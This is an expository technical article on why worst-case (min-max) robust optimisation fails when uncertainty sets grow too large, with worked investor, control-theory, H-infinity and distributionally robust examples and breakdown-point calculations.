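# When min-max robust optimisation breaks down because the uncertainty set is too large

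## What a worst-case decision problem is and the ways it can fail

Robust optimisation is a way of making decisions when nobody can put reliable probabilities on what might happen. The decision-maker chooses a set of plausible models of the world, called the uncertainty set, finds each decision's worst result across that set, and picks the decision whose worst result is least bad. Engineers use this method to design controllers, fund managers to build portfolios, and machine learning researchers to train image classifiers that are hard to fool with tampered pictures. If the uncertainty set is too small, the truth may lie outside it and the worst-case guarantee is of little use, but if the set is too large, the method can stop giving a usable answer.

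The idea comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who first outlined it in 1939. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called a decision rule minimax if no other rule has a smaller maximum risk, meaning expected loss. He thought such a rule reasonable when the statistician has no prior (probabilities assigned to the possible truths before seeing data). He also described the problem as a game in which Nature picks the true distribution and the statistician picks the rule. He admitted that we can hardly say Nature wants to do harm, but argued that a statistician who cannot see Nature's choice may sensibly behave as if it did. According to the University of St Andrews biography of Wald, opinions differ on how much this owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

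### The problem, and an investor

Let L(x, u) be the loss from decision x when model u is true. The worst-case problem is to choose x to minimise the maximum of L(x, u) over all u in the set U(ρ). The radius ρ limits how far models in the set may lie from a central estimate, called the nominal model. An imagined opponent, called nature, sees x and then chooses u to maximise the loss. When the objective is a gain instead of a loss, the problem becomes a max-min, in which x is chosen to maximise the minimum gain.

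An investor puts a share x of her money, between 0 and 1, into an asset and leaves the rest in cash that earns nothing. She estimates the asset's return at 5%, but knows only that the true figure lies within ρ percentage points of that. In the worst case the asset returns (5 − ρ)%, so a share x guarantees her a return of x(5 − ρ)% on her money. To maximise this guarantee, she invests everything if ρ is below 5 and nothing if it is above 5.

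| Radius ρ | Lowest return | Best share x | Guaranteed gain | Shares that guarantee 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 5% | 0.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 1% | 1 | 1% | only x = 1 |
| 5 | 0% | all tie | 0% | none |
| 7 | −2% | 0 | 0% | none |

The guaranteed gain never rises as you go down the table, and the same holds for any worst-case problem with nested sets. Enlarging a set keeps every old possibility and adds new ones, so the worst case of each decision gets worse or stays the same, and so does the best of those worst cases. Chamberlain (2000), in *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility*, applies this when the full set is too big to handle, using the worst-case risk over a few of its members as a lower bound on the worst-case risk over the whole set.

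### Budgets and penalties

The investor's problem is in budget form, where nature may pick any model within a fixed radius. In the penalty form, nature may pick any model at all but incurs a penalty, with weight θ, for its distance from the nominal model. A smaller θ reduces this penalty and makes the decision-maker more cautious. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) compares the two forms for economic planning problems, measuring distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It shows that for each budget problem with a solution, some θ leads to the same decision. Finding a budget that matches a given θ requires the extra assumption that it makes no difference whether the decision-maker or nature moves first.

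The conversion is easy to do by hand for the investor. Let nature choose any return r, but penalise it by adding θ to the investor's total for each point between r and 5. If nature lowers the return by d points, the total is 5x − xd + θd. When x is at most θ, lowering the return cannot reduce the total, so the worst case is 5x. When x exceeds θ, each point reduces the total by x − θ, so the total falls without limit. She therefore invests x = θ if θ is below 1, and everything if θ is 1 or more.

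Every radius below 5 therefore corresponds to θ = 1, and every radius above 5 to θ = 0. All the weights in between correspond to a radius of exactly 5, where her choices tie. The two forms can thus recommend the same decisions but respond quite differently to tuning. Lowering θ slowly moves x gradually from 1 to 0, whereas raising ρ slowly makes x jump from 1 to 0 at ρ = 5.

### Five failures

An oversized uncertainty set can cause five different failures: an infinite worst-case value, infeasibility, an uninformative solution, the lack of a saddle point, and an algorithm that fails on a problem that has an answer. They are easy to confuse because each may first appear as meaningless solver output, but they need different fixes.

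A worst-case problem has a value of minus infinity only when every permitted decision has a worst case of minus infinity. In the penalty form above, our investor can always avoid this by choosing x = 0. Suppose, though, that the rules of her fund oblige her to hold at least a fifth of the money in the asset. Then for any θ below 0.2, every permitted share exceeds θ and so has a worst case of minus infinity. The criterion gives the same value to a holding of 20% as to a holding of 100%, though the difference matters a good deal to her. Hansen and colleagues call a weight θ admissible if some decision keeps the objective above minus infinity. Any weight larger than an admissible one is also admissible, so there is a single threshold, here 0.2, called the breakdown point. The classic example comes from control theory.

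Whether a breakdown point exists depends on how the modeller measures distance. If the penalty is θ times the squared distance, the worst-case shift in the return is x/(2θ) points, which lowers the investor's penalised objective by x²/(4θ). This reduction can be large, but it is finite for every positive θ, so there is no breakdown point.

The term "breakdown point" has an unrelated meaning in robust statistics, where it is the share of bad data an estimator tolerates before that data can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single extreme observation can do this to a mean, while a median tolerates bad data until it makes up about half the sample. In a decision problem, the breakdown point is a radius or a penalty weight, not a share of contaminated observations.

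The problem can become infeasible when the decision must satisfy a requirement under every model in the set. If the investor must guarantee a gain of 1%, she needs x(5 − ρ) ≥ 1. At ρ = 4 only x = 1 satisfies this, and for larger ρ no choice of x does. This limit is called the radius of robust feasibility, which *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) defines as the supremum of the set sizes at which the constraints can still hold. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) gives an example with two inequalities in one unknown, where the limit is √2 and, as in the investor's problem, only one point is feasible at the limit.

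*Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs with Uncertain Data* (2014) explains why such a limit must exist when the set is a ball around all the numbers in a linear constraint. Once the ball is big enough, it contains the constraint "0 times x is at least 1", which no x satisfies. The investor faces the same constraint if she can borrow without limit. At ρ = 4.9 she can still guarantee 1% by borrowing, with x = 10, but at ρ = 5 the set includes a return of zero and no amount of borrowing helps. If she lowers the guarantee to 0.5%, she can meet it without borrowing up to ρ = 4.5.

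The solver reports success even when the solution is uninformative. At ρ = 7 the investor gets a definite answer, x = 0, with a finite worst case. But she would get the same answer if her estimate were 1% or 6.9%, so the research behind it doesn't affect her decision unless it puts the estimate above 7%, which would bring her back into the market. Whether a solution is uninformative therefore depends on the range of estimates the data could plausibly have produced. The tie at ρ = 5 is a similar failure, because the criterion doesn't rank any choice above another and the software's answer is arbitrary.

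Size alone doesn't determine whether this happens. In *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, Chassein and Goerigk (2016) studied sets that keep their shape while growing around a nominal scenario. They showed that a decision's worst-case cost is its nominal cost plus a penalty, which is the size of the set times a factor that depends on its shape. One of their applications is finding the cheapest path through a network. If the possible error on each link is proportional to its estimated cost, the worst case multiplies every path's cost by the same factor, so the nominally best path stays best however large the set grows. If the possible error is the same number λ on every link, the penalty is λ times the number of links. A three-link path with a nominal cost of 6 then has a higher worst-case cost than a direct link costing 10 once λ passes 2. For large enough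 λ, the best worst-case path is always one with the fewest links, and nominal costs only break ties.

A subtler failure is the lack of a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating. So far the investor has moved first and nature has replied. If nature moves first instead, the investor does at least as well, and where a saddle point exists, both orders give the same value. The original investment problem has one at every radius; for ρ = 3 it is x = 1 against a return of 2%. Now suppose the investor must stake everything on one of two bets, one paying the amount by which the return exceeds 5% and the other paying the exact opposite. If she moves first, her worst case is −ρ whichever bet she takes. If she moves second, she picks the winning bet and never gets less than 0. The gap between the two values is ρ, so it grows with the uncertainty set.

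Splitting the stake evenly would close that gap, and randomising often closes it too. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* gives a table of three decisions that pay 7 or 5, 4 or 8, and 9 or 1, depending on which of two states holds. The best guarantee is 5, but if nature has to commit first, the decision-maker gets at least 8. If both sides randomise, the two values meet at 6, with the decision-maker choosing the first option with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Von Neumann proved that randomising always closes the gap when both players have finitely many options, but it may not when they have infinitely many. Wald gave an example in which two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins 1 from the smaller. Even with randomising, the player who commits first can guarantee no more than −1, while the player who replies can get as close to 1 as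 she likes.

A problem without a saddle point may still have a best worst-case decision, but it lacks the stability of a saddle point, where neither side gains by learning the other's plan. A modeller who swaps the order of minimisation and maximisation for convenience can also get a guarantee that is too optimistic.

Finally, the problem may be well posed but the algorithm may fail to solve it. Let the investor sell the asset short as well, so that x runs from −1 to 1, and keep ρ = 7. The answer is still x = 0. Suppose a program looks for it by updating x and the return r simultaneously, in each round raising x by s times the current r and lowering r by s times the current x. Each round multiplies x² + r² by exactly 1 + s², so unless the pair starts at zero, it spirals outward until it hits the limits. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, although averaging over the rounds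 with shrinking steps does find x = 0. An algorithm can also miss the worst model in its search and report a guarantee that doesn't exist. The size of the set hasn't made the problem unanswerable in either case, and shrinking the set may only hide the bug.

### Ordinary over-caution

Worst-case methods are usually criticised for being too conservative, which is a matter of degree. In the example, we can represent the investor's discomfort with risk by subtracting 2.5x² from her worst-case gain. With an estimate of m per cent, she then maximises (m − ρ)x − 2.5x², and her best share is (m − ρ)/5 when that lies between 0 and 1. For m = 5, she invests everything at ρ = 0, 40% at ρ = 3 and 20% at ρ = 4. In the last two cases she may be giving up a lot of expected gain, but she would still invest 20 percentage points more if new data raised her estimate by a point. She can weigh the lost gain against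 the protection she gets. Once ρ reaches 5, she invests nothing at any estimate below 5, so small changes in such an estimate have no effect and there is no longer anything to trade off.

### Complete ignorance

Uncertainty sets often contain probability distributions, and the decision-maker then compares worst-case averages. The standard foundation for this is maxmin expected utility. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls; urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the same colours. People are indifferent between the colours within either urn, but they prefer to bet on A. No single probability for urn B fits both preferences. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a person holds a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set.

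Their theorem derives this rule from conditions on preferences. The two most important are that mixing two options with the same sure thing never changes their ranking, and that mixing two equally good options never makes the person worse off. Anyone whose preferences meet these and a few other standard conditions chooses as if by a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors. The theorem does not specify how large the set should be, and Hansen and colleagues point out that it leaves the choice open in any particular application.

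Suppose somebody considers any mix between 40 and 60 red balls possible in urn B. A bet on red is then worth 40% of the prize (taking the utility of losing as zero), which is less than the 50% from urn A but more than nothing. If they instead admit every prior, including one that puts all its weight on the worst state, an act's lowest expected utility is the utility of its worst outcome. The criterion then reduces to the older minimax rule, as Chamberlain notes. Any two acts with the same worst outcome tie, so a free bet on urn B ties with no bet at all. Refusing the bet is inadmissible by Wald's own standard, because taking it is never worse and sometimes better, but the rule can't exclude refusing.

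One repair is to break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, a rule known as lexicographic maximin. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* characterised it for this setting. The rule favours taking the free bet. If the investor considers a finite list of returns, it also tells her to invest everything at ρ = 5, where the worst return is zero and all the others are positive. At ρ = 5.1, though, there is no tie to break, and the rule tells her to hold cash again. Chamberlain cites a condition that addresses the source of the problem. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable provided that the set contains only reasonable distributions.

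## Control problems: when no policy has a finite worst case

In a control problem, a controller acts repeatedly on a system with a state x, such as a ship's distance from its course. At each step the controller observes x and applies a correction u. A policy is a rule for choosing u from everything observed so far. The usual cost is the sum of x² + u² over all steps. With no final step and no discounting, that sum is finite only if the state shrinks to zero, so nature can make it infinite by preventing that.

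### A correction of uncertain strength

Let the next state be ax + bu, where x is the current state and u is the control. The growth factor when the controller does nothing is a, so an error doubles at every step if a = 2. The coefficient b scales the correction. It is 1 in the nominal model, but at every step an adversary sees u and then chooses any b within ρ of 1.

The correction u = −ax would bring the state to exactly zero if b were 1. When b is off by at most ρ, the next state is off by at most aρ|x|, so this policy guarantees a growth factor of aρ per step. While ρ is at most 1, no policy guarantees less. To see why, call the next state y₁ when b = 1 − ρ and y₂ when b = 1 + ρ. Whatever u is,

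(1 + ρ)y₁ − (1 − ρ)y₂ = 2aρx.

If y₁ and y₂ were both smaller in size than aρ|x|, the left-hand side would be smaller in size than 2aρ|x|, which is impossible. So at least one of the two extremes leaves a state of size aρ|x| or more, and nature can pick that one. (Once ρ exceeds 1, the controller doesn't even know which way the correction pushes. The best guarantee is then a, from doing nothing.)

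Suppose a > 1 and the system starts away from zero. If aρ ≥ 1, nature can keep the state from ever shrinking, so every policy has an infinite worst-case cost, even if it is nonlinear or uses memory. The breakdown point is ρ = 1/a, or 0.5 for a = 2. Below that point, the policy u = −ax has a cost of at most (1 + a²)/(1 − a²ρ²) times the square of the starting state. For a = 2, no policy has a lower worst-case cost than this one when ρ is between about 0.21 and 0.5.

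| Radius ρ | Best guaranteed growth factor | Lowest worst-case cost (multiple of starting x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 13.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 26.3 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

From ρ = 0.21 up to the breakdown point, the best policy is always u = −2x, so only the cost can warn that breakdown is near. Past that point, the worst-case cost can't be used to compare these policies either. At ρ = 0.6, u = −2x limits growth to a factor of 1.2 per step, while doing nothing lets the state double, but both have an infinite worst-case cost. Discounting doesn't help much. If each step counts for 95% of the one before, the breakdown point moves from 0.5 to about 0.513.

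Letting the controller learn helps much more. Suppose b is unknown but fixed from the start. After one step with a nonzero u, the controller can calculate b exactly from the change in the state, then apply u = −ax/b to bring the state to zero. At ρ = 0.6 and a = 2, a first correction of −2x followed by an exact one costs at most 42.4 times the square of the starting state. The worst case stays finite for every ρ below 1. At ρ = 1 the set includes b = 0, where corrections have no effect and learning b cannot help.

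The improvement comes entirely from memory. A controller restricted to u = −Kx, with the same K at every step, does no better when b is fixed, because for any K one of the two extreme values of b still gives a growth factor of at least aρ. Random noise in the system would also prevent the controller from calculating b exactly after one step, and the state would keep growing while the controller estimated b. Treating a constant but unknown b as one that changes at every step therefore makes the uncertainty set much larger, even though ρ is the same.

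### Putting a price on disturbances

Nature can also push the system from outside. In the penalty form it may add a disturbance w of any size, at a price. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture in a series of open teaching materials for economists, gives the Bellman equation for this problem. A Bellman equation defines the cost of being in a state today through the cost of the state it leads to tomorrow. This one reads

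J(x) = min over u, max over w of { x'Rx + u'Qu + β[J(Ax + Bu + Cw) − θw'w] }.

Here x, u and w may each be a list of numbers. The matrices A, B and C determine how they combine into the next state, R and Q set the costs, and β is the discount factor. A prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so w'w is the sum of the squares of the entries of w. J(x) is the total cost from state x onwards and has the form x'Px for some matrix P.

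To find P, take nature's problem first. Write z = Ax + Bu for where the system would go undisturbed. Nature then chooses w to maximise

z'Pz + 2z'PCw − w'(θI − C'PC)w,

where I is the identity matrix. If θI − C'PC is positive definite, meaning that v'(θI − C'PC)v is above zero for every nonzero v, the last term is a true penalty that eventually outweighs the middle one. Nature's best choice is then w = (θI − C'PC)⁻¹C'Pz, and the maximum works out as z'D(P)z, where

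D(P) = P + PC(θI − C'PC)⁻¹C'P.

If instead v'(θI − C'PC)v is negative for some direction v, nature can choose w = sv and increase s. The damage and the penalty both grow in proportion to s², but the damage has the larger coefficient, so the total has no upper limit. In the borderline case, where the expression is exactly zero, the total is unbounded unless the controller has set u so that z'PCv, and therefore the middle term, is zero.

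Substituting nature's reply leaves the controller with an ordinary problem in which D(P) replaces P. Requiring the resulting cost to be x'Px again gives a Riccati equation for P. When θ is very large, D(P) is almost equal to P, and the policy is almost the linear-quadratic regulator, which ignores disturbances.

Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard's 1995 book on H-infinity control treats the problem as a game played over a fixed number of steps. In their approach, positive definiteness at every step guarantees that the game has a unique saddle point, and therefore a value. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the same game into economics as the multiplier problem. In the version in their *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (2004), random shocks hit the economy and nature shifts their average by w. Hansen and Sargent first limit the expected discounted sum of w'w, then replace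 the limit with a penalty parameter θ. Citing Başar and Bernhard, they report that the decision-maker's rule is the same whether nature commits to a whole plan at the start or chooses step by step.

They also show that the rule would be the same if the random shocks were all zero, so a noiseless example is enough to find the policy and the breakdown point. The size of the shocks still matters, because nature acts through the same matrix C that carries them. Doubling C multiplies the breakdown value of θ by four.

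The order of moves starts to matter when the condition for a finite worst case fails. One example is a single-step problem in which the cost is u² plus the square of the next state, x + u + w, and nature maximises this cost minus a penalty θw², with θ = 0.8. If the controller moves first, nature can make the penalised cost arbitrarily large for every u. If nature moves first, the controller can choose u to offset part of the disturbance, and the value is about 1.33x².

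In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) treat the breakdown point as the greatest lower bound of the admissible weights. Their proof that each weight θ has a matching budget applies only to weights above that point.

### A worked example

Let x, u and w be single numbers, let the next state be x + u + w, and let the cost per step be x² + u² − θw² with no discounting. Then D(p) = pθ/(θ − p), the best policy is u = −Kx with K = D(p)/(1 + D(p)), and the Riccati equation is p = 1 + K. After some algebra it becomes

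p² − p = θ/(θ − 1).

| Weight θ | Positive root p | K | Is p below θ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.618 | 0.618 | yes |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | yes |
| 2.2 | 1.943 | 0.943 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | equal |
| 1.5 | 2.303 | 1.303 | no |

As θ falls, the controller corrects a larger share of each error, until at θ = 2 it corrects all of it. Under this policy, u = −x, the next state equals the disturbance w. Each disturbance adds 2w² to the next step's cost, w² for the state and w² for correcting it, while nature incurs a penalty of θw². At θ = 3, the penalty exceeds the added cost, so nature loses by disturbing the system. At θ = 2, the two are equal, and the value is twice the square of the starting state. At θ = 1.5, nature gains 0.5w² from each disturbance, and since w has no limit, the worst case is infinite.

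That calculation covers only u = −x. Working backwards from a last step at which only x² counts shows that every policy fails at θ = 1.5. At that last step p is 1, and one step earlier the Riccati equation gives p = 1.75. One step before that, nature chooses w to maximise 1.75(x + u + w)² − 1.5w², which grows without limit in w for any u. So two disturbances are enough to make the worst case infinite. Adding more steps can't help the controller, because nature can set the later disturbances to zero and later costs are never negative.

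The breakdown point depends on how long the problem lasts. It is 1 with one disturbance, 1.71 with two and 1.93 with three, and it approaches 2 as the horizon lengthens. A weight that works in a short trial can fail when the same controller runs indefinitely.

### A root that isn't the value

The Riccati equation at θ = 1.5 still has a positive root, p = 2.303, even though the worst-case cost is infinite. A program that repeats the backward calculation without checking p against θ converges to this root, passing through 1, 1.75, 2.11 and 2.24. It then reports K = 1.303 with no error message.

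The formulas for u and w only set slopes to zero. With p above θ, nature's total curves upwards in w, so the formula for w gives the disturbance that does the least harm. Substituting this disturbance makes D(p) equal to −4.30. The controller's cost then curves downwards in u, so the formula for u gives the control that maximises the cost.

Without disturbances, the policy's cost is 2.97 times the square of the starting state, compared with 2 times for u = −x and 1.62 times for the ordinary regulator. A user who lowered θ from 2 to 1.5 for more protection would get a policy that performs worse without disturbances and, as the next calculations show, with them too.

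Published formulas don't always include the check. QuantEcon's lecture also covers a stochastic version, in which nature chooses the whole distribution of the shock and is penalised for its KL divergence from the nominal one. (The same policy minimises an average of the exponential of the cost.) For this version, QuantEcon requires only that a matrix built from I − θ⁻¹C'PC be nonsingular, which in the scalar case means that 1 − p/θ isn't zero. At the false root it is −0.54, so the condition is met. The cost formula also contains the logarithm of 1/det(I − θ⁻¹C'PC), and here the problem would show up as the logarithm of a negative number. But if nature can do unlimited damage in two directions instead of one, the determinant is positive again and the logarithm doesn't reveal the problem. The safe test is whether the smallest eigenvalue of θI − C'PC is above zero.

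In other problems, breakdown occurs when the Riccati equation no longer has a real root. One example is a system with no control, whose next state is 0.5x + w and whose cost is x² − θw². Its Riccati equation has two positive roots when θ is above 4. They merge at p = 2 when θ = 4, and there is no real root when θ is just below 4. At the merger, p is half of θ, so nature's problem at each step still has a finite maximum. The total damage becomes unbounded below θ = 4 because it accumulates from step to step.

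QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* gives an economic example with the same algebra. A consumer decides how much to save while doubting her income forecasts, and a parameter σ = −1/θ measures her doubt. The lecture sets the lower limit on σ at the point where a square root in the solution stops being real. With the values in its code, a discount factor of 0.9971 and a shock variance of 0.01, this limit is about −0.00021. A program fails visibly at such a limit, but in the controlled example above, the root stays real and positive from θ = 2 down to 1, even though it is false throughout that range.

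Working backwards from zero and comparing p with θ at each step detects both cases. When the roots no longer exist, p increases at each step until it exceeds θ.

The step-by-step check no longer applies in continuous time. Hansen and colleagues let nature change the system's drift, and at any instant the penalty on that change outweighs its effect for every positive θ. The breakdown appears in the solution instead. If the state x moves at rate u + w, where u is the control and w is nature's change to the drift, and the cost rate is x² + u² − θw², the Riccati equation gives p = √(θ/(θ − 1)) and u = −px. As θ falls to 1, both the cost and the strength of the correction go to infinity.

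### The H-infinity norm and the small-gain theorem

Engineers usually describe the threshold through the H-infinity norm, which is the largest amplification that any disturbance w can cause in the controlled system when it starts at zero. To calculate the amplification for a given disturbance, they divide the sum of x² + u² over all steps by the sum of w² (the energy of the disturbance) and take the square root of the result.

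The breakdown value of θ is the square of the smallest norm that any policy can achieve. If θ is above the squared norm of some policy, then under that policy every disturbance from rest incurs a penalty larger than the loss it causes. If θ is below the squared norm of every policy, then under each policy some disturbance causes a loss larger than its penalty. In a linear system, making that disturbance ten times larger makes the difference a hundred times larger, so the worst case is unbounded.

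In the worked example, the worst disturbance for a K between 0 and 1 is a steady push w. The state settles at w/K, and the cost per step is (1 + 1/K²) times w². The factor 1 + 1/K² is the squared norm. It is 3.62 for the ordinary regulator, which ignores disturbances and has K = 0.618, and it falls to 2.48 at K = 0.823, 2.12 at K = 0.943 and 2 at K = 1. Above K = 1 the controller overshoots, the worst disturbance alternates in sign, and the squared norm rises again. It is 5.55 for the false policy at θ = 1.5, which makes that policy more vulnerable than the ordinary regulator. The smallest achievable norm is therefore √2, and its square, 2, is the breakdown point.

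Protecting against the worst case raises the average cost even above the breakdown point. Under random noise with a variance of 1, the regulator's average cost per step is 1.62 and that of u = −x is 2, about 24% more. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) studies a compromise modelled on adversarial robustness in machine learning, in which the system faces both random noise and a worst-case disturbance of limited size.

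The norm can also be interpreted in terms of frequencies, since any disturbance is a mix of slow and fast oscillations. Under the ordinary regulator in the worked example, the squared amplification is 3.62 for a steady push and 0.72 for one that alternates at every step. Under u = −x it is 2 at every frequency. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) finds the same flattening in Laurence Ball's model of monetary policy. The central bank's ordinary rule is most vulnerable to slow-moving errors in the model, so the worst-case shocks are persistent. The robust rules adjust interest rates more aggressively, and their amplification varies less across frequencies.

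Their robust criterion sums, over frequencies, the logarithm of the difference between θ and the squared amplification. The logarithm exists only if θ is above the highest peak of the squared amplification, which is the same threshold as before. They interpret θ as a bound on how fast performance deteriorates as the model gets worse, and suggest choosing it by how hard the worst-case model would be to detect in the available data. In the worked example, the policy for θ = 3 guarantees a cost of at most 1.823 times the square of the starting state, plus 3 for each unit of disturbance energy. The breakdown point is the smallest cost per unit of disturbance energy that any policy can guarantee.

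The H-infinity norm also explains the first example, in which nature changed the strength of the correction. The next state can be written as ax + u + w, where w = (b − 1)u, so the error in b acts as a disturbance no larger than ρ|u|. Under u = −ax, the next state is w and the next correction is −aw, so the amplification from w to u is exactly a. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the signal by at most aρ.

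By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is stable if the product of the worst amplifications around it is below 1. To prove this, let ‖u‖ be the square root of the summed squares of u, γ the worst amplification from w to u, and c the contribution of the starting state. Then ‖u‖ ≤ c + γ‖w‖ ≤ c + γρ‖u‖, so if γρ is below 1, ‖u‖ is at most c/(1 − γρ). In the example the smallest achievable γ is a, so the condition becomes ρ < 1/a, the same limit found by direct calculation.

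The theorem uses only a bound on the size of the error. It treats a constant b like one that changes at every step, so it can't show that a learning controller copes with every ρ below 1. If the theorem's condition fails, some perturbation of the permitted size may destabilise the loop, but the modeller may have had good reason to exclude that perturbation.

### Limiting the total energy instead

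Suppose the worked example has no penalty on disturbances, but nature's disturbances are limited to a fixed total energy E over all time. Under u = −x, the cost is exactly 2x² plus twice the energy nature uses, where x is the starting state, so it can't exceed 2x² + 2E. If E is a million, the worst case is about two million, which is large but finite. The same bound holds for every finite E, so this budget form has no breakdown point.

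A simple calculation links the fixed-budget and penalty forms. Under a penalty of θ per unit of energy, nature in effect chooses its own energy E to maximise the worst-case cost at E minus θE. In this example, each extra unit of energy raises the worst-case cost by at least 2, however much nature has already used. With any penalty below 2, such as 1.5, nature therefore always gains by using more energy, whereas a fixed budget caps E. Hansen and colleagues prove the general version of this relation.

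In the example, θ = 3 corresponds to a budget of 0.094 times the square of the starting state, and θ = 2.2 to a budget of 0.24 times the square. Every budget of at least a third of the square corresponds to θ = 2, and no budget corresponds to a lower θ. Raising the budget tenfold from that point increases the guaranteed cost but leaves the recommended first correction at u = −x.

Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, solve the budget problem for general linear systems over a finite number of steps. They describe applications of this kind of control to helicopters, distillation columns and nuclear reactors. A solution exists for every starting state and every budget. In a region around zero, where the budget is large compared with the state, the best policy is the linear H-infinity controller. Outside that region the best policy is nonlinear, and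 it approaches the ordinary regulator as the starting state grows, because the fixed energy budget becomes small relative to the state.

Their method minimises over a Lagrange multiplier, which corresponds to θ, and restricts it to values at or above a threshold. Lecture slides by Rawlings give the requirement for one step as G'PG − λI having no positive eigenvalue, where G and λ correspond to C and θ. This allows equality, unlike the positive definiteness needed earlier. Equality is an ordinary case in the budget form, since every large budget leads to it, but the saddle point in definite moves is then lost. Mannini and colleagues cite earlier work by Garry Didinsky and Başar showing that the starting states divide into two regions, one with a saddle point in definite moves and one where the players would have to randomise. The controller has a best worst-case policy in both regions.

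The result is different when each disturbance is limited separately. Mannini and Rawlings (2026) solve that problem over a finite number of steps, with one multiplier for each step and a policy that is again nonlinear in the state. If the worked example has no final step and |w| can reach e at every step, the disturbances can always keep the state at size e or more. The undiscounted total is then infinite for every policy, however small e is. This comes from adding up endlessly many steps rather than from an oversized set, and replacing the total with an average per step makes the worst case finite. Under u = −x, the average is at most 2e².

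Using the average cost per step doesn't help in the first example, where the disturbance is (b − 1)u. This disturbance can grow with the correction u, which has to grow with the state. Once aρ exceeds 1, the disturbance can make the state grow at every step, and the average cost is infinite too. Replacing the errors in b with outside disturbances of fixed total energy would give a finite worst-case cost, but that cost would no longer cover the errors the modeller was worried about.

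## Sets of probability distributions: when the worst-case average is infinite

In distributionally robust optimisation, the uncertainty set contains probability distributions instead of individual outcomes. The decision-maker minimises the average cost under the worst distribution in the set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann place the method between stochastic programming, which minimises average cost under a single known distribution, and ordinary robust optimisation, which considers only the worst outcome. They trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

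Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so recent work usually defines the set as all distributions within a chosen radius of a nominal distribution. The nominal distribution is often the empirical one, which gives each past observation equal weight. Researchers measure distance in several ways, and for the same loss function, one measure can keep the worst-case average finite at every radius while another makes it infinite at every positive radius.

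Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to accept a risk for a fixed premium. The cost C is the claim, which averages 1 under the nominal distribution. A cautious insurer accepts only if the premium exceeds the worst-case average claim.

### From a penalty to an exponential average

Let P₀ be the nominal distribution and P an alternative. The KL divergence KL(P, P₀) is the average, under P, of the logarithm of L, where L is the number of times likelier an outcome is under P than under P₀. The divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to something P₀ rules out. In the penalty form, nature chooses P to maximise

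E_P[C] − θ·KL(P, P₀),

where E_P is the average under P.

To solve this, let Z = E₀[exp(C/θ)] be the nominal average of exp(C/θ), and suppose it is finite. Let P* be the distribution that multiplies the nominal probability of each outcome by exp(C/θ)/Z, where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. From the definition of KL divergence,

KL(P, P*) = KL(P, P₀) − E_P[C]/θ + log Z.

Multiplying by θ and rearranging gives

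E_P[C] − θ·KL(P, P₀) = θ log Z − θ·KL(P, P*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Nature's best choice is therefore P*, and the penalised worst case is

θ log E₀[exp(C/θ)].

For example, let the claim be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and let θ = 2. Nature raises the chance of the larger claim from 50% to 73%, which raises the average claim to 1.46. The penalty is 0.22, so the penalised worst case is 1.24.

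If Z is infinite, the worst-case average cost is also infinite. The identity holds for the cost capped at a number n, and its right-hand side grows without limit as n rises. The true cost is at least the capped cost, so its worst-case average is at least as large for every n.

The final formula no longer involves an opponent. Risk-sensitive control minimises it to reflect an aversion to variable costs. When θ is large, the formula is roughly the mean cost plus its variance divided by 2θ. A risk-averse controller who trusts her model therefore makes the same decisions as a risk-neutral one who lets nature distort the model subject to a penalty. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) uses this identity to turn a risk-sensitive control problem, of a type common in investment management, into a game.

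### Quadratic costs and neurotic breakdown

Let the cost be ½S(d + w)², where d is the distance from a target after the controller has acted, w is normal noise with mean zero and variance Σ, and S sets the price of missing the target. The nominal average of exp(cost/θ) is then proportional to the integral, over all w, of

exp( S(d + w)²/(2θ) − w²/(2Σ) ).

The first term in the exponent comes from the cost and the second from the normal density. For large w, the exponent behaves like ½(S/θ − 1/Σ)w². If θ is above SΣ, this is negative, the integral is finite, and the penalised worst case is

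½Sd²/(1 − SΣ/θ) − ½θ log(1 − SΣ/θ).

If θ is below SΣ, the exponent grows with w² and the integral is infinite. At θ = SΣ the squared terms cancel and the exponent is a constant plus a multiple of w, so the integral is still infinite. The following values are for d = 0 and S = Σ = 1.

| Weight θ | Penalised worst case | Noise variance nature chooses | Mean cost at that variance |
|---|---|---|---|
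| infinite | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.32 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1.01 | 2.33 | 101 | 50.5 |
| 1 | infinite | none is worst | no limit |

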